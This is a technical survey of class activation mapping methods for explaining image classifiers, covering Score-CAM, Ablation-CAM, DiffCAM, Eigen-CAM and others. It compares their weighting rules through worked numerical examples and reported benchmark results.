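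Score-CAM's weights are external because they come from running the whole network on new inputs, but each activation map helps determine its own weight by supplying the mask. The score therefore measures how much evidence the network finds in the area the map covers, which can differ from how the head uses the channel. For example, a fourth channel might be active over the whole left half of the image but have a trained "dog" weight of zero, so it contributes nothing to the dog score. Because its mask shows the dog, Score-CAM still gives it as large a weight as the dog channel, and it spreads brightness into the empty bottom left corner.

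The rescaling in step 2 adds another distortion by discarding the size of the activations. A channel with a peak of 0.08 can produce the same mask as one with a peak of 8, and if $A_3$ were (1, 1, 1, 1.1) instead of uniform, its mask would be identical to the cat's. The method restores size when it multiplies each weight by the original activation map, so a weak channel adds little to the heatmap even if its weight is too high. A strong channel that is active almost everywhere can distort the heatmap more, because its mask may show one small area while its activation map brightens the whole image.

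The additive shift that softmax classifiers permit also affects weights from masked images. Adding 2 to the cat channel's weights, as before, raises the dog score of the cat's corner from −1 to 3. Score-CAM's weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the peak of the dog map moves onto the cat. Using probabilities in step 4 would prevent this. *Score-CAM* introduces the model's output as a probability in its text, but its algorithm uses the class score before softmax, so implementations can differ.

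*Score-CAM* supports its approach with an example of what it calls "false confidence" in Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM gave three activation maps weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. The map with the largest weight covered the animal's head, but it raised the class score least when each map was used as a mask. This shows that the two measures of importance can disagree, but it is weak evidence against gradients, because the network may not recognize a head shown alone even if the head contributes a lot when the body is visible.

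The result can also depend on whether the mask reveals an area or hides it. In a picture of two similar dogs, either dog may be enough for a high score, so revealing one raises the score a lot, while hiding one barely lowers it. One variant of Poly-CAM weights an activation map by the rise in confidence when the map reveals part of the image, another by the fall when the map hides that part, and a third combines the two.

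### Removing one channel

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, avoid masks by making the change inside the network. Their method sets one activation map to zero, runs the head again and records the relative fall in the class score:

$$a_k = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(k)}}{S_c}$$

Here $S_c^{(k)}$ is the score without channel $k$. In the example with the pooled head, the dog score is 1. It falls to −1 without the dog channel, rises to 2 without the cat channel and stays at 1 without the uniform channel, so the weights are 2, −1 and 0. Unlike Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM can give a negative weight to a channel that lowers the class score.

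With a linear head of this kind, removing a channel takes away exactly what it contributed, so

$$a_k = \frac{w_k^c \bar A_k}{S_c}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{S_c}\sum_k w_k^c \bar A_k A_k\Big)$$

Ablation-CAM counts the size of the activations twice, once in the weight and once in the map that the weight multiplies. Before ReLU, its dog map is (8, 0, 0, −8), whereas the original CAM map is (8, 0, 0, −4). The original CAM map gives the exact contributions, so Ablation-CAM doubles the cat's effect relative to the dog's.

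The same distortion affects positive evidence. Suppose two channels are each active in a single cell. One has an activation of 1 and a trained weight of 4, and the other has an activation of 4 and a trained weight of 1. They add the same amount to the class score, and original CAM shows them equally bright. Ablation-CAM gives them equal weights and then multiplies by the activations, so the second appears four times as bright as the first.

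This does not seem to hurt Ablation-CAM in tests that mask the image with the heatmap. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (Jung and Oh, 2021) reports an Average Drop of 13.21% for Ablation-CAM on ImageNet with ResNet-50, against 15.80% for Grad-CAM. At the last layer of that network, Grad-CAM should reproduce original CAM's exact division of the score, and XGrad-CAM should match Grad-CAM. XGrad-CAM nevertheless scored 13.36%, so nearly all of Ablation-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM could come from differences in implementation.

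Dividing by the class score causes a simpler problem. If that score is negative, as it can be for an unlikely class, the division reverses the sign of every weight. Channels that support the class then get negative weights, and ReLU can remove them from the map.

### Sharing the score among the channels

Removing channels one at a time can miss evidence that several of them share. Suppose the dog score is the summed activation of two channels, capped at 3. If each channel's activations sum to 4, removing either one leaves the score at 3, so Ablation-CAM gives both a weight of zero, even though removing both would lower the score to 0.

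The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, handles such cases by considering every order in which the channels could be added. A channel's share is the average rise in the score when it joins:

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[F\big(B_k^{\pi}\cup\{k\}\big) - F\big(B_k^{\pi}\big)\Big]$$

$N$ is the number of channels, $\pi$ runs over all orders, and $B_k^{\pi}$ is the set of channels that come before $k$ in order $\pi$. $F$ is the class score when all channels outside the set are zero. If the two dog channels have totals of 4 and 1, the larger adds 3 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so its share is the average, 2.5. The smaller adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its share is 0.5. The shares add up to the score of 3, whereas the drops used by Ablation-CAM would be 2 and 0, which add up to only 2.

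The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 channels, far too many to calculate the shares exactly. Jung and Oh estimate them with LIFT-CAM, which needs one backward pass. LIFT-CAM uses DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with a reference, here zero. At each non-linear unit, DeepLIFT replaces the gradient with the total change in output divided by the total change in input. In the example, the input rises from 0 to 5 and the output from 0 to 3, a ratio of 0.6. The two channels get 2.4 and 0.6, which are close to the exact shares and have the correct sum.

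To check the estimates on VGG-16, Jung and Oh averaged over 10,000 random orders and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting weights and each method's, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional. On ImageNet the similarity was 0.980 for LIFT-CAM, 0.972 for Ablation-CAM, 0.489 for Grad-CAM and 0.195 for Score-CAM. Shared evidence therefore seems to have little effect on Ablation-CAM's accuracy at this layer. Score-CAM scores areas of the image rather than channels, and its weights can't be negative, which fits its low similarity. LIFT-CAM's estimates get worse further from the output, where more non-linear units intervene, and its similarity fell to 0.879 two convolutional layers earlier.

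Better estimates of the Shapley values did not always produce better heatmaps. When Jung and Oh increased the number of random orders from 1 to 10 and then 100, the Average Drop on PASCAL VOC improved from 22.93% to 17.53% and then 16.71%. On ImageNet it improved only from 28.16% to 27.48%, and even a single random order gave a lower Average Drop than LIFT-CAM (29.15%).

Using a fair share as a channel weight also counts the activations twice. The share is the channel's whole contribution to the score, so it already includes the size of the activations, and the weighted sum multiplies by them again. With a linear head, LIFT-CAM's weights are proportional to Ablation-CAM's, as Jung and Oh point out, and they produce the same double counting. For a channel's total brightness to equal its share, the share must be divided by the channel's total activation. With the pooled head, this division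 leads back to the original CAM weights.

ShapleyCAM avoids the double counting by dividing the score among positions instead of channels. In the method proposed by Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, each position in the grid is a player, and it brings the activations of all channels at that position. Cai approximates the output $U$ with its first and second derivatives at the actual activations, which gives a formula for the shares and makes repeated runs unnecessary. Each activation then has the weight

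$$W_k(x,y) = \frac{\partial U}{\partial A_k(x,y)} - \frac{1}{2}\,[\mathbf{H}\mathbf{A}]_k(x,y)$$

where $\mathbf{A}$ contains all the activations and $\mathbf{H}$ all the second derivatives of $U$. The correction accounts for the way the gradient changes as activations disappear. Multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the channels gives the estimated share of each position, and a variant called ShapleyCAM-H does this. ShapleyCAM itself averages the weights over each activation map, as Grad-CAM does, so its map shows the estimated shares only where the weights are constant across the map.

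For a linear head and an ordinary class score, the second derivatives are zero and ShapleyCAM reduces to Grad-CAM. Cai instead uses $U = S_c + \ln P_c$ as the score to explain. The logarithm of the probability depends on the class's score relative to those of the other classes, and the class score keeps the gradient from vanishing when the network is almost certain. The second derivatives then come from the softmax. Their effect was tiny in Cai's test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. With ResNet-50, the Average Drop was 13.85% for ShapleyCAM and 13.84% for Grad-CAM applied to the same $U$. Because $U$ contains the class score, the additive shift can still alter the map.

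### Choosing weights together or in groups

Opti-CAM starts with a set of positive weights that add up to one, uses them to combine the activation maps, then rescales the result and masks the image with it. It adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise the class score of the masked image, and repeats the process. Interactions between channels affect the weights because the network always scores the image under the combined mask, rather than under each channel's mask separately.

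In the dog example, again assuming that masking empties the hidden cells, the search would push the cat channel's weight towards zero. That would hide the cat and raise the dog score from 1 to 2. The search finds the mask that gives the highest dog score, but this doesn't quite explain why the original image scored 1, because the mask removes the cat's negative effect. Opti-CAM also optimizes nearly the same quantity that several faithfulness tests measure, which gives it an advantage in those tests.

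Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM need one run per channel, although Ablation-CAM has to rerun only the head. The number of runs does not distort the weights, but it encourages shortcuts that might. Feng, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster-CAM*, sort similar activation maps into a few clusters, average the maps in each cluster and use each average as a mask. They keep only the average maps with the highest and lowest class scores and subtract one from the other:

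$$L = \beta\,\tilde A_{\text{highest}} - (1-\beta)\,\tilde A_{\text{lowest}}$$

The balance $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. With six clusters, the method needed 6 runs per image instead of 256. It forms the clusters from the activation maps alone, then uses the external scores to choose which two clusters to use.

Subtraction restores the negative evidence that Score-CAM's softmax removes, but the lowest-scoring cluster does not necessarily count against the class. In a picture of a guenon, a kind of monkey, the lowest-scoring cluster covered the face. Feng and colleagues conclude that the face counts against "guenon" because similar-looking langurs have black faces. The low score could equally mean that the network can't identify a guenon from its face alone. The heatmaps also changed noticeably as the number of clusters varied from 2 to 8, and the best number differed between images.

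### What replaces the missing part

Any method that hides part of an image must fill the hidden area with something, and Score-CAM uses zeros. After the usual preprocessing, which subtracts the average colour of the training images, zero corresponds to a flat grey. Few training photographs show a soft-edged patch of an animal surrounded by grey, so a low score may mean that the patch lacks evidence or that the network handles such pictures badly. A network can fail in this second way even when the whole object is visible, as ResNet-50 did when it mislabelled the insect on plain black.

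Liang, Li and Jiang, in *Generating Self-Attention Activation Maps for Visual Interpretations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that a mask can add misleading evidence. In their example, ResNet-50 labels a picture "ferret" with 44% confidence, but labels it "polecat" with 42% after a single pixel is changed. They reason that if one pixel can do this, a large mask is very likely to cause errors. The inference is shaky because they describe their pictures as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. A smooth mask not designed to mislead may do less harm per pixel, although it changes far more pixels.

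The proposed remedy, SA-CAM, changes both the masked image and the formula for the weights. It cuts out the area where an activation map is strong and scores the cut-out. It then multiplies this score by the sum of one and the score of a masked image with a blurred, noisy or constant fill. Next, it adds a term based on gradients, so that a channel gets a high weight mainly when both the scores and the gradients support it. Finally, it applies a softmax across the channels.

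SA-CAM still relies on masking. Its cut-out sets everything outside the chosen area to transparent white, but an ordinary classifier needs a colour at every pixel, so some fill remains. The second factor explicitly uses a masked image. The gradient term may correct some masking errors, but it also brings back the weaknesses of gradients. Liang and colleagues compared SA-CAM with Score-CAM on five groups of ImageNet pictures. The average insertion score rose slightly, from 0.400 to 0.407, but the deletion score worsened from 0.054 to 0.060.

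Ablation-CAM doesn't fill in pixels, but it also needs a baseline, and zero is not always neutral. After a ReLU, zero usually means that the channel's pattern is absent. But a channel that is active in almost every image may have a typical value well above zero, and the head has rarely received values far from that. In the running example, the cat channel's mean activation is 2. If 2 were also its average over the training images, replacing the channel with that average would leave the dog score unchanged, and its weight would be 0 instead of −1. Both weights are correct, but −1 measures the channel's effect relative to zero activation, while 0 measures its effect relative to its average activation.

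The choice may matter more for some networks. *DecomCAM* (2024) found that Ablation-CAM was an outlier on CLIP, a large model trained to match images with captions, and suggested that setting activation maps to zero may not suit such models.

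## Weights computed from other images

Score-CAM compares each masked image with a blank one, and Ablation-CAM compares each channel with zero activation. DiffCAM, by Li and colleagues, instead uses a group of real photographs as the reference. The original CAM's weights also depend on other images, because the network learned them in training, but the network uses those weights to compute the class score and never uses DiffCAM's weights.

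### How DiffCAM finds its weights

DiffCAM first averages each activation map over its grid, which turns an image into a list of numbers, one per channel. Write $\mathbf z$ for the list that belongs to the explained image and $\mathbf z_1, \dots, \mathbf z_n$ for those of the references. Two summaries describe the reference group:

$$\boldsymbol\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf z_i, \qquad \mathbf S = \sum_i (\mathbf z_i - \boldsymbol\mu)(\mathbf z_i - \boldsymbol\mu)^\top$$

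The vector $\boldsymbol\mu$ is the average reference, and the matrix $\mathbf S$ is $n$ times the covariance matrix. The diagonal of $\mathbf S$ measures how much each channel varies among the references, and the other entries show which channels rise and fall together.

Any set of weights $\mathbf w$ turns an image into a single number, $\mathbf w^\top \mathbf z$. DiffCAM looks for the weights that put the explained image far from the average reference on this scale while keeping the references close together. It maximizes the ratio

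$$J(\mathbf w) = \frac{\big(\mathbf w^\top(\mathbf z - \boldsymbol\mu)\big)^2}{\mathbf w^\top \mathbf S\,\mathbf w}$$

Doubling $\mathbf w$ does not change $J$, so we can fix $\mathbf w^\top(\mathbf z - \boldsymbol\mu) = 1$ and make the denominator as small as possible. At the minimum, the derivative of the denominator, $2\mathbf S\mathbf w$, must be a multiple of the derivative of the constraint, $\mathbf z - \boldsymbol\mu$. Therefore

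$$\mathbf w \propto \mathbf S^{-1}(\mathbf z - \boldsymbol\mu)$$

When the channels vary independently, each channel's weight is the image's distance from the average reference in that channel, divided by the channel's spread. The heatmap is the usual weighted sum of the image's own activation maps.

### The data or the decision boundary

Li and colleagues prefer the reference data to the decision boundary, the border at which the predicted class changes. Their example is a classifier that uses reading and writing scores, with writing counting for more, to predict whether a student will pass a language test. One student writes as well as the average passing student but reads poorly, so the classifier predicts a fail. A gradient gives writing the larger weight because the prediction is more sensitive to it, whereas DiffCAM gives reading the larger weight because that is where this student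 differs from those who pass.

We can reach this sensible account of the student without ignoring the classifier. Suppose the classifier computes 0.7 × writing + 0.3 × reading and the pass mark is 60. The average passing student has 70 in both, while this student has 70 in writing and 30 in reading, for a total of 58. Multiplying the classifier's weights by the student's distance from the average gives 0 for writing and −12 for reading, so reading still explains the fail. In this example, comparing the student with a reference helps, and leaving out the classifier adds nothing.

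Computing the weights without the classifier also has a drawback. If another classifier ignored a feature, that feature could not explain its predictions, yet DiffCAM would give it the same weight. Li and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a ResNet-50. When they replaced the parameters of its classifier layer with random numbers, the heatmap did not change at all. It changed strongly when they then randomized the deep convolutional layers. They conclude that DiffCAM is closely tied to the model's behaviour. It is more exact to say that DiffCAM is tied to the model's features, because the same heatmap cannot explain both the original predictions and those of a random classifier.

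The weights can still resemble the classifier's. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) studies a linear problem with two features and two classes. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the weights of the best possible classifier for such a problem as $\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}(\boldsymbol\mu_1 - \boldsymbol\mu_2)$, where $\boldsymbol\mu_1$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_2$ are the class means and $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. DiffCAM uses the same formula but replaces one class mean with the image itself. Its weights should therefore be close to the trained ones if the image is typical of its class, the references represent the alternatives and the classifier is nearly optimal. But Li and colleagues assume a linear classifier on the final features, and with average pooling, original CAM can take the exact weights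 directly from that classifier. The case for DiffCAM is stronger when a network has no classifier. Li and colleagues applied it to two such models, MoCo-v3 and DINO, which were trained without labels.

A DiffCAM heatmap also has trouble showing what an image lacks, because it mostly shows what the image has and the references don't. In the test example, the important difference is a low reading score, so reading gets a negative weight. If a channel responds to a red wing patch and the explained bird has none, the channel's activations are close to zero, and no weight can make them bright.

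### How DiffCAM performed

Li and colleagues tested faithfulness on 1,000 random ImageNet images with two networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. Using a procedure called ROAD, they replaced the top 25%, 50% and 75% of image pixels, as ranked by each heatmap, with the average of neighbouring pixels and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. They describe DiffCAM's result as "competitive" with those of the other methods, a modest claim for a method meant to correct a basic error in gradient weights.

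Their localization test used 500 ImageNet images, each with one box and an object that filled less than half the frame. The table gives the overlap between heatmap and box, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when pixels inside the box rank above those outside. LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, weights each cell by its own positive gradient.

| Method | ResNet-50, overlap | ResNet-50, AUPRC | Inception-v3, overlap | Inception-v3, AUPRC |
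|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.528 | 0.727 | 0.524 | 0.726 |
| Score-CAM | 0.511 | 0.709 | 0.564 | 0.771 |
| LayerCAM | 0.535 | 0.738 | 0.583 | 0.792 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.447 | 0.634 | 0.524 | 0.726 |
| DiffCAM | 0.534 | 0.741 | 0.583 | 0.794 |

DiffCAM and LayerCAM score almost the same. On ResNet-50, DiffCAM's overlap is 0.006 higher than Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should produce the same map on that network, but their overlaps differ by 0.081. Implementation details may therefore affect overlap more than the source of the weights does.

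DiffCAM had a clearer lead on chest X-rays. Li and colleagues trained Inception-v3 to detect pneumonia in one data set and a collapsed lung in another, then compared the heatmaps with marked areas of disease. DiffCAM's AUPRC was 0.492 for pneumonia and 0.093 for collapsed lungs, compared with 0.467 and 0.076 for Grad-CAM. Comparing patients with healthy people should highlight disease whether or not the classifier relies on it, so these results are useful to someone looking for disease but are weak evidence about what the classifier uses.

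The same caution applies to the test of DiffCAM on bird photographs, which measured whether a heatmap picks out the body parts that distinguish two species. The correct answers came from people's annotations, not from the network. DiffCAM's precision was 0.61 for pairs of similar species and 0.83 for random pairs, compared with 0.60 and 0.81 for GALORE, an earlier method for such comparisons.

### How the references change the map

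This example reuses the dog and cat picture, with only its first two channels. The dog channel has the activation map (4, 0, 0, 0) and the cat channel has (0, 0, 0, 8), so $\mathbf z = (1, 2)$. The table shows DiffCAM applied with three sets of four references, each listed as a dog value followed by a cat value.

| References | Mean | Weights | Heatmap before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat pictures: (0, 2), (1, 2), (0.5, 1), (0.5, 3) | (0.5, 2) | (1, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
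| Dog pictures: (0.5, 1), (1.5, 1), (1, 0), (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0, 4) |
| Other cat pictures: (0, 1), (1, 3), (0.5, 1), (0.5, 3) | (0.5, 2) | (2, −0.5) | (8, 0, 0, −4) |

Li and colleagues applied DiffCAM to a photograph of an Airedale terrier and a cow. With water buffalo as the reference images, the heatmap highlighted the terrier, and with Lakeland terriers, it highlighted the cow. The network, the photograph and the prediction were the same in both cases. Both maps reasonably describe how the photograph differs from the references, but at most one can be a good account of why the network chose its label.

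The third set has the same mean as the first, and the weights change only because the two channels now tend to rise together. For these references,

$$\mathbf S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf S^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The explained image's cat value equals the average, yet the cat channel gets a weight of −0.5. The weights happen to equal the trained "dog" weights from the earlier example. Some reference set can therefore reproduce the classifier's map, but DiffCAM's formula doesn't specify which one.

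Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) defines a suppressor variable as one that carries no information about the answer but is statistically related to a feature that does, and it gives lighting and weather as possible examples in photographs. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case. One channel records a signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = s + d$, and another records only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The signal is $x_1 - x_2$, so the weights are 1 and −1, although the second channel contains no signal. A trained classifier uses such a weight in its computation, whereas DiffCAM's weight comes from correlations among the references. A large weight in DiffCAM therefore doesn't guarantee that the image differs from the references in that channel.

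The number of references also affects the heatmap. With a single reference, $\mathbf S$ is zero and has no inverse. Li and colleagues add a small constant $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry of $\mathbf S$ before inverting it, so a single reference gives weights proportional to $\mathbf z - \mathbf z_1$, the difference between the two images. In their example, comparing a photograph of a car with only its nearest neighbour produced a heatmap that highlighted a bridge. With more references, the heatmap highlighted the body of the car instead.

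Even 100 references are few compared with the 2,048 channels in ResNet-50's last layer. The deviations of 100 images from their mean can span at most 99 directions, so in at least 1,949 directions the references appear not to vary at all. The denominator of $J$ is zero there, and $\lambda$ decides the outcome. Suppose two references have the values (0, 0) and (0, 2), and the explained image has (1, 2). The image differs from their mean by 1 in each channel, and the weights are

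$$\mathbf w = \left(\frac{1}{\lambda},\ \frac{1}{2+\lambda}\right)$$

The dog channel's weight is 201 times the cat channel's if $\lambda$ is 0.01, but only 3 times if $\lambda$ is 1. A channel that happens to be inactive in a small sample can dominate the heatmap.

For their ImageNet tests, Li and colleagues averaged the features of each class and used the 100 class averages nearest to the image as its references. If $\mathbf S$ comes only from those averages, it has this gap and also omits the variation within each class. They mention that $\mathbf S^{-1}$ can be calculated in advance from the training images. That would largely fill the gap, but $\mathbf S$ would then describe a different population from the 100 references.

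### Subtracting reference activations

Libra-CAM keeps the classifier in the calculation. Lee and Han, in *Libra-CAM*, multiply the gradient of the class probability by the difference between the image's activation and a reference's, cell by cell:

$$I_r(x,y) = \rho\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A_k(x,y)}\,\big(A_k(x,y) - A_k^{r}(x,y)\big)\Big)$$

$A_k^r$ is the reference's activation map, and $\rho$ rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The references are training images for which the network gives the class a probability below 0.0001. Lee and Han conjecture that subtracting them removes features irrelevant to the class. Unlike in DiffCAM, a channel that does not affect the class probability gets a gradient of zero, whatever the references contain.

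The formula comes from a linear approximation of the probability. Lee and Han prove that the approximation's error approaches zero as the step from the image towards the reference shrinks. But the change in probability also approaches zero, so the map divides up only the change over a tiny first step and may not account for the whole difference in probability between the two images.

Subtracting cell by cell also puts the reference's layout into the map. In the running example with two classes, the gradients of the dog probability for the dog and cat channels are proportional to (2.5, −1.5). If the reference is a picture with no dog and a cat with an activation of 28 in the top right, its dog probability is about 0.00003. The map before rescaling is then proportional to (10, 42, 0, −12), so its brightest cell is the top right, which is empty in the explained image.

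To limit the effect of bad references, Libra-CAM masks the image with each map $I_r$, keeps the maps that give an unusually high class probability, and averages them. This step would probably remove a map that highlights an empty corner. Libra-CAM then tries ten thresholds on the average, setting values below each one to zero, and keeps the version that gives the highest class probability.

Filtering and threshold selection account for most of Libra-CAM's reported advantage. Lee and Han combined rises and falls in confidence on masked images into one score, where higher is better. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the score was 0.173 without references, 0.180 with them, 0.224 after filtering and 0.273 after choosing the threshold. The references contributed 0.007 of the 0.100 gain. The other two steps select maps by the class probability of a masked image, which the score also measures.

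### Searching a data set for a formula

SyCAM, by Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, uses other images to choose a formula for the weights. The user supplies a data set, a measure of heatmap quality and a set of building blocks. In the main version, the building blocks are Grad-CAM's averaged gradients, the same gradients with all but the highest 5, 10, 20 or 50 set to zero, and the weights of Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. SyCAM combines them by addition, multiplication and ReLU. It discards formulas that score the same as an earlier one on a few images, and tests the rest on larger and larger samples. A new formula replaces the current best if its average score is higher and it scores higher on at least half of the images.

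The evaluation used Average Drop, where lower is better, on VGG-16 and 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. A search limited to gradients rediscovered a simplified form of Grad-CAM++, with a drop of 20.49%, compared with 30.38% for Grad-CAM. A search using all the building blocks produced the sum of Score-CAM's and Ablation-CAM's weights, with a drop of 15.63%, slightly better than Score-CAM's 16.17%.

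The best formula depended on the measure. For VGG-16 on ten ImageNet classes, the search found a mixture of gradients, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weights when it used a deletion test, and Score-CAM itself when it used an insertion test. The gains were small and were measured on the same images used in the search, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new images. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also ran the search on 2,913 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, scoring maps by their overlap with expert masks. That search rewards agreement with the experts even where the network depends on something else, and tuning to any measure carries a similar risk.

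Once SyCAM has a formula, it no longer needs the data set. It then computes a new image's weights from that image's own gradients and scores, so the images in the data set affect heatmaps only through the formula, which is the same for every image.

### Comparing classes instead of images

A comparison doesn't need reference images. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, subtract the channel weights of a similar class $d$ from those of the class $c$ being explained:

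$$a_k^{c,d} = a_k^c - \gamma\,a_k^d$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison and is 0.6 by default. The standard method averages the result over the three most similar classes. In one example, the network must distinguish a blue grosbeak from a grandala, another blue bird. Grad-CAM highlights the blue body, which raises the score of both species, while Finer-CAM highlights the wings, where the two species differ.

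All of this information comes from the classifier, so the map changes if the classifier's weights do. This also avoids the problems DiffCAM has when its photographs are unrepresentative or too few. The choice of comparison class still matters. For one yellow bird, comparisons with three similar species highlighted the wing, the head and the back respectively. Each map shows which features favour the bird's class over one other class.

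Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM with linear classifiers on top of CLIP's image features. They removed the top 5% of pixels and measured how much further confidence fell in the correct class than in the most similar class. On photographs of 525 bird species, this relative drop rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM. Comparing with only the second most likely class gave 0.198, but comparing with only the fourth gave 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second class directly optimizes the relative drop. The standard deletion score, where lower is better, hardly changed, falling from 0.079 to 0.076.

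The supplement to *Finer-CAM* repeats the tests with features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels. The relative drop again improved in nearly every comparison, although for Score-CAM on the 525 bird species it fell from 0.042 to 0.036. The method often failed when the classifier's prediction was wrong.

Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax output unchanged. Subtracting the other classes, scaled by $\gamma$, removes this shift completely only when $\gamma$ is 1, as in DiffGradCAM's difference between scores. At the default $\gamma$ of 0.6, 40% of the shift remains in the heatmap.

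## Weights computed from the activation maps themselves

Methods with self-derived weights don't need reference images, as DiffCAM does, or a classifier, as Finer-CAM does. Instead of using a classifier head, each method has a rule for which activations are important. The rule may favour large values, a pattern that many channels share, a location where a few channels stand out, or a map with varied values. None of these rules takes into account whether the head uses the activations that the rule favours.

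### Averaging the maps

LaFAM, by Karjauv and Albayrak, has the simplest rule. It averages the $K$ activation maps of the target layer at each position:

$$\bar A(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k A_k(x,y)$$

LaFAM averages the $K$ activation maps, so every channel has the weight $1/K$, whatever the image. It then rescales the average to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. If fixed weights are a fault, the fault is greater in LaFAM than in original CAM, whose weights are also the same for every image but differ between channels and classes.

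In the earlier picture, with a dog in the top left and a cat in the bottom right, the dog channel is (4, 0, 0, 0), the cat channel is (0, 0, 0, 8) and the third channel is 1 everywhere. Their average is (1.67, 0.33, 0.33, 3), which rescaling turns into (0.5, 0, 0, 1). The uniform channel doesn't affect the rescaled map because it adds the same amount at every position. The cat is twice as bright as the dog because its channel's peak value is twice as large.

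Karjauv and Albayrak take each activation after a ReLU to represent a positive contribution to the output, because these activations are never negative. But a positive activation can still lower a class score, because the head can multiply it by a negative weight. With the pooled head from the earlier example, the cat channel lowers the dog score by 1. The average shows where the layer is active, but not whether that activity counts for or against a class.

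The size of an activation is also partly arbitrary. Suppose the dog channel's values were four times as large and its classifier weights a quarter as large. Every image's class scores and original CAM map would stay the same, because the two changes cancel when weight and activation are multiplied. LaFAM's average would become (5.67, 0.33, 0.33, 3), moving the peak from the cat to the dog. Averaging therefore assumes that all channels use a common scale. Many networks normalize their channels during training, which may keep the scales roughly comparable, but the usual form of normalization also gives each channel its own learned scale factor.

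### Projecting onto the strongest pattern

Eigen-CAM looks for one pattern that accounts for as much of the layer's activity as possible. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, arrange the activations in a matrix $\mathbf O$ and factorize it by singular value decomposition. With one row per position and one column per channel, a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels gives 49 rows and 2,048 columns. The heatmap is the projection onto the first column of $\mathbf V$:

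$$\mathbf O = \mathbf U\boldsymbol\Sigma\mathbf V^\top, \qquad L = \mathbf O\mathbf v_1 = \sum_k v_{1,k}\,A_k$$

Among all sets of weights whose squares add up to one, $\mathbf v_1$ gives the heatmap with the largest sum of squared values.

Researchers disagree about whether these numbers are channel weights. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin say that their method, Eigen-CAM, avoids any "form of weighting features", and *MetaCAM* (2023) also states that it does not follow the general CAM formula. Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models*, call $\mathbf v_1$ the weight vector. Their description matches the formula, since each $v_{1,k}$ multiplies one activation map before the sum.

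In the example, the weights are 0.011 for the dog channel, 0.991 for the cat channel and 0.131 for the uniform channel. The map is about (0.17, 0.13, 0.13, 8.06). After rescaling, the dog's corner has a brightness of 0.005, which is too dim to see, compared with 0.5 in LaFAM's map.

The cat takes over because of a property of the first singular vector:

$$v_{1,k} = \frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}\sum_{x,y} A_k(x,y)\,L(x,y)$$

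Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value. A channel gets a large weight if it is strongly active where the heatmap is bright, and channels with very large values largely determine where the heatmap is bright. Large activations therefore count twice, as they do in Ablation-CAM.

The effect can be abrupt. Without the uniform channel, the dog and cat channels do not overlap, and their weights are exactly 0 and 1. The dog would still vanish from the map if its activation were 7.9 rather than 4, but at 8.1 the cat would vanish instead.

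Real layers have hundreds of overlapping channels, so agreement between channels matters as well as the size of their activations. Three dog channels, each with an activation of 5 in the top left, would beat the single cat channel, because their squares add up to 75 and the cat's to 64. Eigen-CAM therefore highlights the pattern with the most combined activity, and redundant channels add to that total. The head, however, could give all three dog channels a weight near zero.

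Bany Muhammad and Yeasin justify the rule by assuming that a trained network preserves all the relevant spatial features and smooths out the rest, so the strongest pattern in the last layer should be a relevant one. But a classifier for a thousand classes has to keep features for all of them, and a feature relevant to "cat" may be irrelevant to "dog". The assumption is more plausible for the predicted class. In the example, "cat" has the higher score, 1.5 against 1, and original CAM's "cat" map is also bright only in the bottom right after ReLU.

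### Centring and sign

Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting each channel's mean, a step that Eigen-CAM's published formula omits. Subtracting the means turns the dog channel into (3, −1, −1, −1), the cat channel into (−2, −2, −2, 6) and the uniform channel into zeros. The weights become −0.21, 0.98 and 0, and the map becomes (−2.58, −1.75, −1.75, 6.08).

Centring removes the influence of channels that are active everywhere, which seems desirable, but it also gives the dog's corner the lowest value in the map, below the two empty corners. This happens because the dog and cat channels are active in different places. After centring they vary in opposite directions, so the first component gives them weights of opposite sign.

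The sign of the whole component is also arbitrary. Reversing the signs of $\mathbf v_1$ and the matching column of $\mathbf U$ leaves their product unchanged, so software may return either version. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so without centring, one version of $\mathbf v_1$ has all its weights positive or zero, and a program can simply choose that one. If it uses the other version, applying ReLU to the map leaves it blank, and rescaling the map without ReLU makes the cat the darkest spot.

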